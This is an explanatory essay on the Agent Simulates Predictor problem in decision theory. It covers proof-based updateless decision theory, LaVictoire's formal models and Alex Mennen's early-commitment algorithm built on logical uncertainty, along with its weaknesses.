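# Alex Mennen's approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor problem

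## Why does an agent that can simulate its predictor take both boxes?

Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) is a decision theory problem in which an agent seems to end up with less money because it can compute more. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. ASP matters mostly to people who want to define good decisions precisely enough for a computer program to follow the definition. Updateless decision theory (UDT) handles Newcomb's problem well but has trouble with ASP, and Alex Mennen later proposed a modified version of UDT meant to fix this.

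In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor, usually called Omega, forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to one-box.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
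|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column, and the box is already full or empty when the agent chooses. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, therefore recommends taking both. But agents who reason this way find the box empty. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the same kind of problem arises with programmers who can foresee a program's choice nine times in ten. With a Newcomb predictor that accurate, one-boxers would average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000.

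### Drescher's variant

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, proposed ASP in April 2010. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev posted it publicly, with Drescher's permission, in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). In the discussion of that post, Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with having already found a similar difficulty in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Drescher's predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, not on a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full.

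The agent runs the simulation and learns what the predictor did. If the box is full, the agent assigns probability 1 to that fact whichever action it imagines taking, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The same is true if the box is empty. The predictor understands UDT and expects the agent to simulate it, so it can follow this argument, conclude that the agent will two-box, and leave the box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent with a different decision theory would have received the million if it did not two-box here and the predictor could recognise this.

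Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar game, which they take from Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human, who knows only that the agent is a superb predictor, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1. The human's ignorance has the same effect as committing to 9 before the agent chooses.

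One reader objected under *Example decision theory problem* that ASP contradicts itself, since the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's choice when we work out the forecast, but not when we work out the choice. The facts are consistent, because the prediction comes out right. The mismatch is in how the agent reasons about them, and we need a version of UDT precise enough to run to see exactly where.

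### UDT as a search for proofs

UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to choose its algorithm's output by considering all the consequences of the algorithm having that output. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with two identical programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. A causal reasoner treats the other program's probability of cooperating, *p*, as fixed, and calculates an expected payoff of 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting, so it and its twin both defect. A UDT agent considers only the cases that can occur, in which both programs make the same move, so it cooperates.

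UDT is "updateless" because the agent picks a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, before considering what it has observed. This helps in many problems where a predictor acts on what the agent would do. It doesn't obviously help in ASP, because the agent deduces the box's contents from the predictor's source code rather than seeing them, and a policy that ignores observations can still rest on deductions.

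It is hard to define exactly "what follows from the algorithm having that output", because a deterministic agent has only one output. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains that an agent's action is one more fact about the world that contains it, so it is unclear what it means for the agent to choose an action better than the others. Slepnev addressed this in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* by treating the world as a program that calls the agent as a subroutine and returns a payoff. He built on Vladimir Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which built on Dai's UDT.

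A() is the agent's program, which outputs 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and U() is the world program. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a short U() that calls A() twice, once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and once to determine which boxes the agent takes. Anyone who reads U() can prove that A() = 1 implies U() = $1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies U() = $1,000, without knowing how A() works. An agent that acts on such proofs will one-box.

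Proof-based UDT turns this into a procedure. The agent fixes a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, and goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst:

1. Look for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. On finding one, take that action.
2. Otherwise, look for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000, and take that action.
3. Otherwise, do the same for $1,000.
4. Otherwise, do the same for $0.
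5. If all four searches fail, take both boxes.

A search for a proof that does not exist would never end. The designer can prevent this by capping the length of the proofs or by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want a definition of the best choice, whether or not a real machine could compute it.

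### Proofs about actions the agent will not take

In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. This can mislead an agent that reasons by proof. Suppose action 1 pays $5 and action 2 pays $10, and the agent collects proofs about both actions and then takes the one with the higher proved payoff. If it first finds a proof that action 2 pays $0, it takes action 1 for $5. "The agent takes action 2" is then false, so "if the agent takes action 2, it gets $0" is true, and the proof contained no error. A misleading conclusion about an action that is provable only because the agent will not take that action is called a spurious counterfactual.

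Such proofs can arise because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system such as PA (Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers) proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA also proves S. Let S be the statement that action 2 pays $0. If an agent's search is sure to reach a proof of S, if one exists, before the honest proof, the agent will respond to that proof by taking action 1, which makes S true. PA can verify this from the agent's code, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, and the agent takes action 1 and gets $5. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced a primer on the theorem by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, says the theorem is important because it shows the basic self-reference that arises whenever an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

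Searching from the best payoff to the worst gives the agent some protection against false proofs. The agent acts on the first proof it finds, which makes the "if" part of the proved statement true. If the agent then received less than the proved payoff, the statement would be false, which cannot happen if the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. So the agent always receives the payoff it proved for the action it takes, but it has no such guarantee about the action it passes over.

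### The same agent with two different logics

In 2015 LaVictoire showed that whether proof-based UDT succeeds at Newcomb's problem depends on which powers the agent and the predictor each have. He used two formal systems, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and proves that PA is sound. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent or, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA itself is consistent.

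Both results rest on one lemma. Let A() be an algorithm that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a proof of length about log *N* that A() returns within *N* steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of length about log *N* that A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1. (The number *N* has about log *N* digits, so these proofs are little longer than it takes to write the limit down.)

One direction uses soundness. ZFC proves that whatever PA proves is true, so if PA proves A() = 1, then A() = 1. The other direction uses the time limit. If A() returns 1, PA can prove it with a step-by-step record of the program's run. That PA proof may be longer than a fixed multiple of *N* symbols, since each step may need a full description of the machine's memory. But the ZFC proof doesn't have to include it, because it uses only the general fact that PA can trace any computation that stops.

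In the successful case, called Agent Trusts Predictor, the agent searches ZFC proofs of length at most *N*, while Omega searches PA proofs of any length. Omega stops when it finds a proof of which action the agent takes. It puts the million in the box if the proof shows that the agent takes one box, and leaves the box empty if the proof shows that the agent takes both or if there is no such proof.

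The agent's search takes far more than *N* steps, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. But an exponential bound can still be written briefly, so ZFC has a short proof that the agent halts, and the lemma applies. ZFC therefore proves that PA proves A() = 1 if and only if A() = 1, meaning that Omega predicts correctly. The two implications of the ordinary problem, that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000, then follow easily.

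The agent cannot find a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 unless ZFC is inconsistent. If it found one, it would two-box, and ZFC could confirm that by tracing the run. ZFC would then prove that the payoff is both $1,001,000 and $1,000. The same argument rules out a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 and a proof that two-boxing yields $1,000,000. When the agent searches for a proof of a $1,000,000 payoff, it finds the one for one-boxing, which has length about log *N* and so falls under the limit once *N* is large enough. The agent then takes only the opaque box. Because its program halts, PA proves that it one-boxes, so Omega finds the proof and puts the million in the box.

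For Agent Simulates Predictor, LaVictoire next swapped the two methods of proof, so that Omega searches ZFC proofs of length at most *N* and the agent searches PA proofs of any length. The rules for filling the box and the order in which the agent goes through the payoffs stay the same.

This time Omega's program halts within a known limit, so the lemma applies to Omega. ZFC therefore proves that Omega fills the box if and only if PA proves that Omega fills it. We can then reason through the possibilities in ZFC.

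Suppose Omega fills the box. PA then proves that the box is full by tracing Omega's run, and so proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent first looks for an action that provably yields this amount. It cannot act on a proof that one-boxing does, because one-boxing would then have to yield $1,001,000, and it yields only $1,000,000 when the box is full. So the agent two-boxes.

Suppose Omega leaves the box empty. Then PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. No action can yield more with an empty box, so the agent finds no proof when it searches for an action that yields $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. It then searches for one that yields $1,000, finds the proof for two-boxing, and two-boxes.

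The agent two-boxes whatever Omega does. The proof of this in ZFC is short, well within Omega's limit of *N*, so Omega finds it and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

Slepnev had already described essentially the same failure in a 2011 post. His model also gave the predictor a stronger formal system than the agent's, so that the predictor could have short proofs of facts that the agent could prove only at length or not at all. LaVictoire acknowledged the overlap after Slepnev pointed it out.

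The losing agent acts on a correct proof that two-boxing yields $1,000. PA also proves that one-boxing yields $0, since the box is empty, and does not prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. But the box is empty only because Omega proved that the agent would not one-box. The agent holds the prediction fixed while varying the action that was predicted. If this is a mistake, Drescher's informal argument also contains it.

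### Computing power and axioms

Drescher described the problem in terms of computing power alone. In the formal version, the agent has more deductive power, because it can search PA proofs without limit, but the predictor has stronger axioms. In the successful case, the predictor has more deductive power and the agent has stronger axioms. LaVictoire's follow-up, *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, makes the same comparison and shows that the results do not depend on the particular limit *N*.

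That version gives both sides oracles. One oracle reports whether ZFC proves a given statement. The other does the same for PA strengthened with every true statement of the form "all numbers have property P", where a program can check P for any given number. The consistency of PA is one such statement, since it means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. The strengthened PA can settle questions that no ordinary program can, but ZFC still proves it sound, so a version of the lemma holds. An agent with the ZFC oracle one-boxes against a predictor with the strengthened PA oracle, but two-boxes if the oracles are swapped.

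Both inequalities flip together, so comparing the two cases cannot show which inequality costs the agent its million. Changing one at a time is more informative. The first change is to remove the predictor's stronger axioms, so that it too must use PA, with its limit of *N*. A commenter under *Example decision theory problem* argued that the predictor could then no longer find a proof of what the agent will do. Under LaVictoire's rules, a predictor without a proof leaves the box empty. The agent traces the predictor's run, sees this and two-boxes for $1,000, as before. The stronger axioms make the empty box a correct prediction instead of a default, but they do not change the payoff.

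If the predictor's axioms are restored and the agent is instead made too weak to trace Omega's run, the agent still takes both boxes. To prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, it would need to rule out Omega's ZFC search finding a false proof that the agent two-boxes, and PA has no short way to do that. All the agent's searches fail, so it defaults to taking both boxes. In this model, at least, reducing an agent's computing power is not enough to make it one-box. The agent also needs some reason to believe that the predictor is right, which is why some readers doubt that two-boxing is a mistake here.

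## How does Mennen's algorithm lead the agent to take one box?

The agent in ASP loses because it works out what is in the box and then acts on that knowledge. But an agent can choose before it has used all its computing power. Mennen's algorithm relies on the agent settling its choice after a short computation, so that a much weaker predictor can run the same computation and see the result.

Suppose the predictor can run for 1 million steps and the agent for 1 billion, and that simulating one step of another program takes ten steps. If the agent decides after 10,000 steps, the predictor needs 100,000 steps to simulate the decision, a tenth of its budget. If the agent first simulates the predictor's whole run, it decides only after 10 million steps, and the predictor would need 100 million to simulate that. Giving the predictor more steps would not help, because the agent's simulation of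 it would get longer too, and the predictor would still need more steps than it has.

An agent can decide early and keep computing. A program has settled its choice once every possible continuation of its run gives the same output. For example, it might record "one box" as its answer and contain no later instruction that could change the record. In the discussion under *An approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor problem*, the post that links to his PDF, Mennen explains that the agent can commit to one-boxing and finish simulating the predictor afterwards. The predictor simulates the agent up to the commitment, then proves that the agent will one-box whatever it computes next. Drescher, whose objections come later, described approaches of this kind as "stopping the agent before it overthinks the problem".

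### The limited predictor problem

In March 2012, Slepnev had studied a simpler problem about timing, called the limited predictor problem, and gave Wei Dai much of the credit. In this problem, the predictor simulates the agent for *N* steps. If the agent hasn't answered by then, the predictor assumes that it will take both boxes.

An agent with a halting oracle can solve this problem if *N* is large enough. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses the oracle for its proof searches, so its program takes few steps. A predictor that can run the program, including the oracle calls, finishes within *N* steps. The oracle can therefore find a proof that the prediction will be right, and the agent one-boxes.

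Without an oracle, the agent has to search for a proof itself, and whether it finishes in time depends on how briefly *N* can be written. A number is algorithmically random if it has no description much shorter than its own digits. Suppose *N* is such a number with 40 binary digits, which makes it at most about 1.1 trillion. The predictor's program has to contain *N*, so it is more than 40 bits long. A proof about the world program has to quote that program, so it is also longer than 40 bits. An agent that tries all possible proofs in order of length must first try more than 2 trillion strings of up to 40 bits. The predictor reaches its time limit before the agent finds the proof it needs. A larger random *N* doesn't help, because each extra binary digit doubles both the time limit and the number of strings to try.

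The method can work if *N* is enormous but has a short definition, such as 10^(10^(10^100)). The proof then has to quote only a few symbols, and the search for it, though very long, can end well before step *N*.

Slepnev's agent also reasons about its own running time. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = *a* and A() finishes within *g*(*L*) steps, then U() = *u*", where *g*(*L*) is a limit on its running time that depends on the proof length *L*. The time condition makes the proof easier to find. Without it, the statement "if A() = 1, then U() = $1,000,000" has no obvious short proof, because the predictor fills the box only if the agent answers before step *N*. Once the agent has a proof that includes the time condition, it meets both conditions by one-boxing within *g*(*L*) steps.

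If the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 has length *L*, this agent succeeds as long as *g*(*L*) is below the predictor's limit of *N* steps. In Slepnev's example, *g*(*L*) is doubly exponential, roughly 10^(10^*L*), so the agent can handle predictors whose code defines *N* with triple exponentials or something more compact. The agent also chooses how long to run, which is fairly simple in this problem because giving the same answer sooner never lowers the payoff.

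Slepnev's solution still requires the agent to find a proof before it acts, and exhaustive search is very slow. An agent that could act on a good estimate might decide much sooner.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical facts. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. A logical uncertainty engine is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output. Logical inductors are logical uncertainty engines that learn to give high probabilities to statements that have proofs, and low ones to statements that have refutations, well before anyone could find the proof or refutation by deduction.

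The final version of Mennen's algorithm uses such an engine to compare conditional expected utilities. The conditional expected utility of an action *a*, written E[U | A() = *a*], is the average payoff according to the probabilities the engine assigns on the supposition that the agent's program returns *a*. The probability of a particular payoff *u* on that supposition is

P(U() = *u* and A() = *a*) / P(A() = *a*).

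In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that the box is full if the agent one-boxes, and *q* the probability that it is full if the agent two-boxes. Then

E[U | one-boxing] = $1,000,000 × *p*

E[U | two-boxing] = $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000.

One-boxing has the higher estimate whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.001, so the agent doesn't need to be close to certain that the predictor is right. For example, if *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000.

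The same formulas show why the agent has to decide before it simulates the predictor. After the simulation, *p* and *q* are both 1 or both 0, so the agent's estimates no longer link its action to the prediction.

Probabilities also help the agent trust the predictor. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, but an engine can still assign its consistency a high probability, just as most mathematicians would. The agent can then treat the predictor's proofs as probably reliable.

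Maximising E[U | A() = *a*] resembles evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that it would be best news to learn one had taken. A commenter on Mennen's post argued that it is the original form of UDT. The commenter thought that evidential decision theory goes wrong when it conditions on uncertainty about which situation the agent is in, and that an agent should condition only on logical uncertainty. Mennen agreed that he had proposed the original UDT. He hadn't recognised it because his proposal had a flaw that he thought UDT should avoid. A later version, UDT 1.1, fixes this flaw. The original version chooses an output only for the input the agent has received, while UDT 1.1 chooses outputs for all possible inputs together. The difference doesn't matter in ASP because the agent's program receives no input.

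### Actions with probability zero

The formula for conditional probability is undefined when P(A() = *a*) is zero, because it divides by zero. So an agent that is certain it won't take an action can't sensibly estimate that action's payoff. Proof-based UDT has a corresponding weakness, spurious counterfactuals.

Mennen assigns infinite utility to an action if supposing that the agent takes it leads to a contradiction, so the agent would then take that action. If the agent's proofs are sound, it never has to do this. For example, if it found a proof that it won't take both boxes, it would take both and make the proved statement false, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* includes a version of this rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action,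 and takes that action if it can.

The rule covers only proofs the agent could find before deciding. The predictor can still prove afterwards that the agent doesn't take both boxes, by simulating the decision.

A commenter initially doubted that the rule would work with realistic models of logical uncertainty, where nothing separates contradictory suppositions sharply from consistent ones. Estimates simply become less stable as the probability of the supposition approaches zero. When Mennen asked why this was fatal, the commenter tried to write out the objection and concluded that the idea does work. The suggested version picks the action with the highest value of

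E[U | A() = *a*] − *T* × log P(A() = *a*),

where *T* is a small positive constant. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so subtracting it gives unlikely actions a bonus. With *T* = $10 and natural logarithms, an action with probability one half gets a bonus of about $7, and an action with probability one in a million gets about $138. As the probability approaches zero the bonus grows without limit, which reproduces Mennen's infinite utility as an extreme case.

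A bonus this small rarely changes a choice. If one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and almost certain, and two-boxing is worth $1,000, the agent would take both boxes only if the probability of doing so were below about 1 in 10^43,000. But the bonus stops the engine from correctly assigning two-boxing a probability of exactly zero, which keeps the estimates defined.

The commenter's doubts came from a mathematical framework in which the agent's output was random and no similar term seemed to keep the estimates stable. The commenter later found a framework with deterministic outputs, in which the simple formula works. The agent's choices there can look random to a weaker reasoner even though its program involves no chance. This removes the need to add an arbitrary source of apparent randomness, which the commenter had originally proposed instead of infinite utilities.

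### The steps of the algorithm

The following steps are a reconstruction from the discussion under Mennen's post, not pseudocode from his PDF. According to that discussion, the agent compares conditional utilities, treats contradictions as infinitely valuable, gradually increases the power of its estimates, and can commit before it has simulated the predictor. The particular stopping rule, a minimum lead of $100,000, is an assumption added to make the procedure definite.

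The agent starts with the source code of the world program U() and of its own program A(), a list of possible actions, a logical uncertainty engine, and a series of increasing time limits.

1. Run the engine up to the first time limit.
2. Estimate the payoff of each action on the supposition that A() returns it. If the supposition leads to a contradiction, count the payoff as infinite.
3. If one action leads by at least $100,000, commit to it. Later computation can't change the output.
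4. Otherwise, move to the next time limit and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the stronger estimates.
5. If no time limits remain, take the action with the highest estimate.

The agent needs its own source code because the predictor's forecast depends on that code. To estimate whether the predictor will foresee a choice, the engine must account for when A() is likely to commit, much as Slepnev's agent had to reason about its own running time.

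Because the agent moves from weak estimates to strong ones, it can choose while the relevant facts are still uncertain. The commenter who discussed infinite utility thought that this would also help in logical counterfactual mugging. Suppose a predictor asks the agent for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid in the even case. If the agent calculates the digit first and finds that it is even, it has nothing to gain by paying. But if it decides earlier, when odd and even look equally likely, it expects to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying. It can commit to that policy and keep to it after a stronger estimate reveals the digit.

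The minimum lead prevents the agent from committing too early. At the start, the engine's estimates may not yet reflect any link between the action and the prediction. Both *p* and *q* might be 0.5, which makes one-boxing worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. An agent that immediately committed to whichever action was ahead would take both boxes, and the predictor would easily foresee this. The agent has to wait until the estimates reflect the link, then commit before the simulation removes it from them.

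### From the first estimate to the million

Suppose, as before, that the predictor has a budget of 1 million steps and the agent has 1 billion. Suppose also that the agent's time limits are 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 steps and so on, and that the predictor uses ZFC.

After 1,000 steps, the engine has found no connection between the action and the prediction. Two-boxing leads by $1,000, which is too little for the agent to commit, so it continues.

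After 10,000 steps, the engine has accounted for the predictor's code and budget. The predictor has enough time to simulate a decision made at this point, and its axioms are probably consistent. Suppose the engine sets *p* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.05. One-boxing is then worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000, so the agent commits to one-boxing.

The predictor uses 100,000 steps to simulate these 10,000. Within its remaining 900,000 steps, it proves from the rest of the agent's code that nothing can reverse the commitment, so it puts the million in the box. If the agent had waited until the next time limit, simulating its decision would have taken all 1,000,000 of the predictor's steps, leaving none for the proof.

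The agent can now use 10 million steps to simulate the predictor. It learns that the box is full and that taking both boxes would pay $1,001,000. But its output is already fixed, so it takes one box and receives $1,000,000.

In this run, the agent acts on probabilities about the payoffs and about the consistency of the predictor's axioms. It never proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The predictor uses a proof only to establish that the agent will keep to a decision it has already made.

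A program whose only instruction is "take one box" would also win the million here. But Mennen meant his algorithm to be a minimally complex solution that "behaves correctly for good reasons", and the two programs act differently if a coin toss replaces the predictor. Both actions then have the same chance of a full box, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every time limit. The reconstructed agent never commits early and eventually takes both boxes, while the one-instruction program still takes one and gives up $1,000.

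In ASP, though, the agent succeeds only if the engine sets *p* far enough above *q* before the predictor's budget runs out. The values of 0.95 and 0.05 are plausible for an engine that models the problem correctly, but Mennen had no proof that the estimates would favour one-boxing.

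## Does the algorithm always take one box, and where does it fail?

A commenter on Mennen's post immediately asked for the missing proof, doubting that the agent would one-box even if the engine treats the predictor's axioms as probably consistent. Mennen had raised this possible problem in the PDF, but on reconsidering he found it more serious than he had first thought.

### Two-boxing as a sign of bad axioms

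An inconsistent formal system proves every statement. A predictor with inconsistent axioms can therefore prove that the agent will one-box, whatever the agent does. If the predictor acts on that proof, it fills the box, and the agent does best by taking both boxes, which gives it $1,001,000.

Now suppose the agent generally trusts its own judgement and considers what it would mean if it took both boxes. One explanation is that it made a mistake. According to a reply in the thread, the agent can't rule this out, for reasons connected with Löb's theorem, but should be able to give it a very low probability. The other explanation is that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent and two-boxing is the right choice. If that is much more likely, the agent can be nearly certain that the box is full, given that it two-boxes. It may then expect more than $1,000,000 from two-boxing, while one-boxing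 can pay at most $1,000,000.

As before, *p* is the probability of a full box given one-boxing, and *q* is the probability given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.001. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the thread.

| What two-boxing would suggest | *p* | *q* | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
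| The axioms are inconsistent | 0.99 | 0.995 | $990,000 | $996,000 |

In the second row, two-boxing leads by $6,000. That is too little for the reconstructed agent to commit, so it keeps computing until it has simulated the predictor. By then *p* and *q* are equal, and the agent takes both boxes. If the axioms are consistent, the predictor can't have proved that the agent one-boxes, so the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

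*q* can be as high as 0.995 even if the engine assigns a low probability to the axioms being inconsistent. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1% to the axioms being inconsistent and the agent two-boxing for that reason, and 0.005% to the axioms being consistent and the agent two-boxing by mistake. The first possibility is 200 times as likely as the second, so if the agent two-boxes, the probability that the axioms are inconsistent is 200/201, or about 0.995. *q* would be the same if both starting probabilities were a million times smaller, because it depends only on their ratio. So it isn't enough for the engine to assign a high probability to the axioms being consistent.

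The argument depends on how the predictor works. In LaVictoire's formal model, from *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, Omega stops at the first proof it finds of either action. If the axioms are inconsistent, both proofs exist, and the search order determines which one Omega finds first. If it finds the proof of two-boxing first, it leaves the box empty, and the inconsistent axioms give the agent no reason to take both boxes. But the agent doesn't choose its predictor, and a good algorithm should handle either order.

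Two-boxing is arguably right in LaVictoire's model, as a commenter there noted, because the agent can't tell that the predictor's axioms are consistent. That defence is weaker for Mennen's agent, which can take both boxes even when it is almost sure that the axioms are consistent and that a one-boxer would therefore probably find the million.

### Is this a spurious counterfactual?

The commenter who raised the problem called it a possible spurious counterfactual. *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses the term for a self-fulfilling low estimate of an action's value, which leads the agent to avoid that action.

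Another participant in the thread thought the commenter must have meant something closer to a version in which the agent two-boxes because it believes that the axioms are probably consistent but would be inconsistent if it one-boxed. The reply that set out the agent's reasoning kept the original direction, in which two-boxing is evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. A later edit to that reply added that this isn't a spurious counterfactual.

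The difference affects whether experience could correct the error. Here the agent overrates the action it takes, so if it played many similar games, it would two-box, find the box empty and have reason to revise its estimates. The engine would learn that the agent often two-boxes when the axioms are fine. *q* would fall, and the agent would again rate one-boxing higher. But once the agent reliably one-boxed, mistaken two-boxing would again look rare, and the argument for two-boxing could apply again. It isn't obvious that the estimates would settle at a point where the agent always takes one box.

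### The cost of self-trust

Mennen concluded that the algorithm would behave reasonably only if the agent did not trust itself too much. In the illustration, with *p* at 0.99, the agent two-boxes once *q* is above 0.989. This happens when the agent thinks it is about 90 times as likely to two-box because its axioms are inconsistent as to two-box by mistake. If it gives two-boxing because of inconsistent axioms a probability of 1%, it one-boxes only if it gives two-boxing by mistake a probability of at least about 1 in 9,000.

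A doubt of that size hardly matters for a single choice, but Mennen worried about problems with a sequence of decisions, where he expected the consequences to be terrible. An agent that makes a plan has to predict what it will do later. If it had the same doubt about each of 10,000 future choices, and the plan needed all of them to be right, it would expect to complete the plan only about a third of the time, so it might reject a good plan.

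The agent needs less self-doubt if it is surer of the axioms. If it puts the probability that they are inconsistent at one in a million, a self-doubt of roughly one in 90 million is enough. The requirement could therefore matter little in practice for an agent that has good grounds for near-certainty about mathematics. But the agent still has to keep a minimum of self-doubt whether or not the evidence about its own reliability supports it. According to the reply in the thread, an agent that falls for the argument would be wrong to trust itself, since it two-boxes when it shouldn't. We want an agent that can trust itself with high probability and be right to do so.

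### Which facts depend on the action?

The agent's action cannot make a set of axioms consistent or inconsistent. An agent that two-boxes because doing so would be evidence that the axioms are inconsistent reasons much as evidential decision theory recommends. In another forum discussion, about an agent whose action has implications for the consistency of a formal system, one participant said that the agent acts as if it controlled whatever its action implies. Another replied that the system's consistency instead determines what the agent does.

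To succeed in ASP, the agent has to let the prediction vary with its action while holding the consistency of the axioms fixed. It can't hold all mathematical facts fixed, because the prediction is the output of a program and so is also a mathematical fact. An agent that holds the prediction fixed takes both boxes. The conditional expected utility E[U | A() = *a*] doesn't make this distinction. It lets every uncertain fact vary with the action, to the extent that they are correlated under the engine's probabilities.

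Mennen said he would ideally replace conditional expected utility with something more counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would happen if the agent acted differently. He had no coherent way to specify this replacement.

*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes one possible replacement. A Garrabrant inductor is a logical inductor. It works like a market where programs called traders bet on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The post modifies the market to produce a separate set of prices for each action the agent might take. The traders receive the action as an input and bet accordingly, so the agent can read off an estimate for two-boxing without dividing by the probability that it two-boxes.

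This solves the problem with actions of probability zero, but not clearly the problem with axioms. Traders could still bet on inconsistency whenever their input is "two boxes". The market limits traders' bets according to their past results, which it calculates from the actions the agent actually took. If the agent has always one-boxed, a trader with a bad theory of two-boxing has apparently lost nothing by it.

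### Making the simulation part of the answer

Drescher's objections concern the timing of the decision. He proposed two changes to ASP that force the agent to simulate the predictor, and asked whether they would defeat an algorithm that relies on deciding early.

In the simulation-output variant, the agent gets nothing unless it prints a full simulation of the predictor before it says "one box" or "two boxes". Mennen first answered that the agent could commit to one-boxing and then finish the simulation. Drescher replied that the algorithm seemed to have no opportunity to do this. Its possible actions are now whole outputs, each a possible simulation followed by a choice of boxes. To prove that any output is worth more than zero, the agent must prove that the simulation in it is correct.

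In the reconstructed algorithm, the agent loses its chance to one-box when it compares estimates and looks for a clear leader. Suppose the record of the simulation were only 20 binary digits long, far shorter than a real one, so that there were 1,048,576 possible records. If they all looked equally likely to be correct, each complete output would be worth less than $1, and none could lead by $100,000. A leader emerges only when the engine has computed which record is correct. But that record also shows whether the box is full, so the agent two-boxes.

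More self-trust doesn't help either. If the agent were sure that it would print the correct record, then any record it supposed it printed would look correct. Every record followed by "one box" might then seem to be worth nearly $1,000,000, which would leave a million-way tie.

Mennen accepted that the algorithm would need to be modified so that the agent looks for ways to divide its output into parts and considers choosing each part separately, early enough for the predictor to simulate this. The agent could then settle the choice of boxes first and leave the record for later.

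Suppose after 10,000 steps the engine again sets *p* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.05, and gives a probability of 0.99 that the later computation will print a correct record. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $950,000 = $940,500, and two-boxing 0.99 × $51,000 = $50,490. The agent commits to one-boxing, then simulates the predictor and prints the record.

The agent must also decide which divisions to consider. An output of 21 symbols, 20 for the record and one for the choice of boxes, can be cut into consecutive parts in 1,048,576 ways. The agent can't examine them all in its roughly 10,000 steps. Mennen said it would need some heuristic, or rule of thumb, for choosing which divisions to try and how much computation to spend on each. It would then use the division with the highest expected utility. He did not specify the heuristic.

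He also noticed that self-trust would be a problem again, because the agent would need to prove that it will later print the correct record, and Löb's theorem makes it difficult for the agent to prove things about its own future reasoning. He proposed giving the printing to a simpler subroutine, a loop that runs the predictor's code one step at a time and prints each state. The loop makes no decisions and searches for no proofs, so the agent can check that it works without trusting its own reasoning in general.

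An agent that uses estimates needs even less. In the example, one-boxing keeps its $100,000 lead as long as the probability of a correct record is at least about 0.11. Mennen didn't find the variant alarming because he hadn't meant the algorithm to be final or fully general, which seems fair. The repair makes the algorithm more complicated, and the heuristic is a gap, but the agent still wins by committing before it knows the prediction.

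### Making the simulation a key

The simulation-as-key variant is harder to repair. Drescher encrypts the problem description, and the key is the complete simulation of the predictor, written in a standard form. The agent knows in advance only that decryption will reveal the rules, so it has to simulate the predictor before it can learn that there are any boxes.

The algorithm now fails at the start, because it needs the world program's source code to estimate each action's payoff. Without the code, it has no *p* and *q* to compare and nothing to commit to. By the time it has the code, it also has the prediction. Dividing the output into parts doesn't help, since the agent doesn't yet know what any part is worth.

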